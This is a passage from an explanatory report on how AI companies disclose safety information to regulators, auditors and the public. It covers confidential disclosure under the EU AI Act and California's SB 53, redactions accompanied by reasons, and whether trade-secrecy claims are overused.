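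Members of Congress wanted OpenAI to disclose more. Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) publicly asked whether the company had denied METR or Redwood any information they requested, and Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that it hadn't released the logs he had requested. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. The board can demand evidence and decides for itself what to publish, so the operator of a crashed plane can't set the scope.

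#### Disclosure only to a regulator

A company can disclose trade secrets to officials who have a duty to protect them, as under the EU AI Act and the confidential part of SB 53. Unlike an invited auditor, a regulator can return without the company's goodwill. Under the EU Act, the regulator can also fine the company for incomplete answers.

When companies disclose information to officials in confidence, the public can't tell whether the officials understood it or acted on it. California gets only summaries of the internal risk assessments, so it may not notice what a company left out. Confidentiality also makes it harder to detect when officials are too friendly with an industry. The federal review framework is itself unpublished, so outsiders can't see the rules officials apply. A regulator can reduce the problem by publishing totals. From 2027, for example, California must publish an annual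 report on safety incidents that doesn't identify the companies but will let readers see whether incidents are becoming more common.

#### Redactions with reasons

The third method is to publish a redacted document and explain each redaction, as SB 53 requires. For example, a company might usefully explain that it removed two paragraphs of questions about making toxins because they could help an attacker. A note that reads only "trade secret" is much less useful, but SB 53 doesn't clearly prohibit it.

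Nobody routinely compares the redacted version with the original. The attorney general could do so in an investigation, but would first need grounds for suspicion. American courts have a stronger procedure for government records. When an agency withholds requested documents, a judge can make the agency list each one and give a specific reason for withholding it, and can read the originals in private. A similar check on a random sample of AI redactions would discourage companies from redacting information just because it is embarrassing, but it wouldn't provide information about tests that a company never ran or never recorded.

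### Whether companies claim too much secrecy

Critics think AI companies use trade secrecy too freely. A legal fellow quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argued that the companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know". The institute normally defends free speech against government, but it supports California against xAI's First Amendment claim.

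IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business, which seems to support the critics, though IBM isn't a typical case. It put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, so it had much less to lose than a frontier developer. It also sells mainly to businesses, which want to know what is in a model before they build on it, so openness may win it customers in a way that it wouldn't for OpenAI.

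A fairer test is to consider each fact separately and ask what a competitor could do with it.

| Fact | Value to a competitor | Value for checking a safety promise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mix of training data | High | Usually low |
| Detailed design of the model | High | Usually low |
| Total training operations | Some, and more if the model's size is known | High, because legal thresholds depend on it |
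| Overlap between training data and test questions | Low | High |
| How long outside testers had the model before release | Very low | High |
| Exact questions in a weapons test | Low, but dangerous in the wrong hands | High for an auditor, low for most readers |

On this rough sorting, the critics are wrong about the first two rows and mostly right about the others. Companies have good commercial reasons to protect their data mix and model design, and outsiders seldom need either to check a safety promise. Copyright owners do need the data, so trade secrecy is a more serious obstacle to them than to people concerned with safety. But a rival would probably gain little from learning that outside testers had a model for nine days.

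Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 different questions, which also suggests that companies don't always make this distinction. Some of the 27 answers may well be valuable secrets, but the same explanation can't be equally good for all of them. A company that wants to withhold one of the less sensitive facts could explain to an auditor, in confidence, how a competitor would use it. xAI had a chance to give a judge that kind of explanation in March and didn't persuade him.
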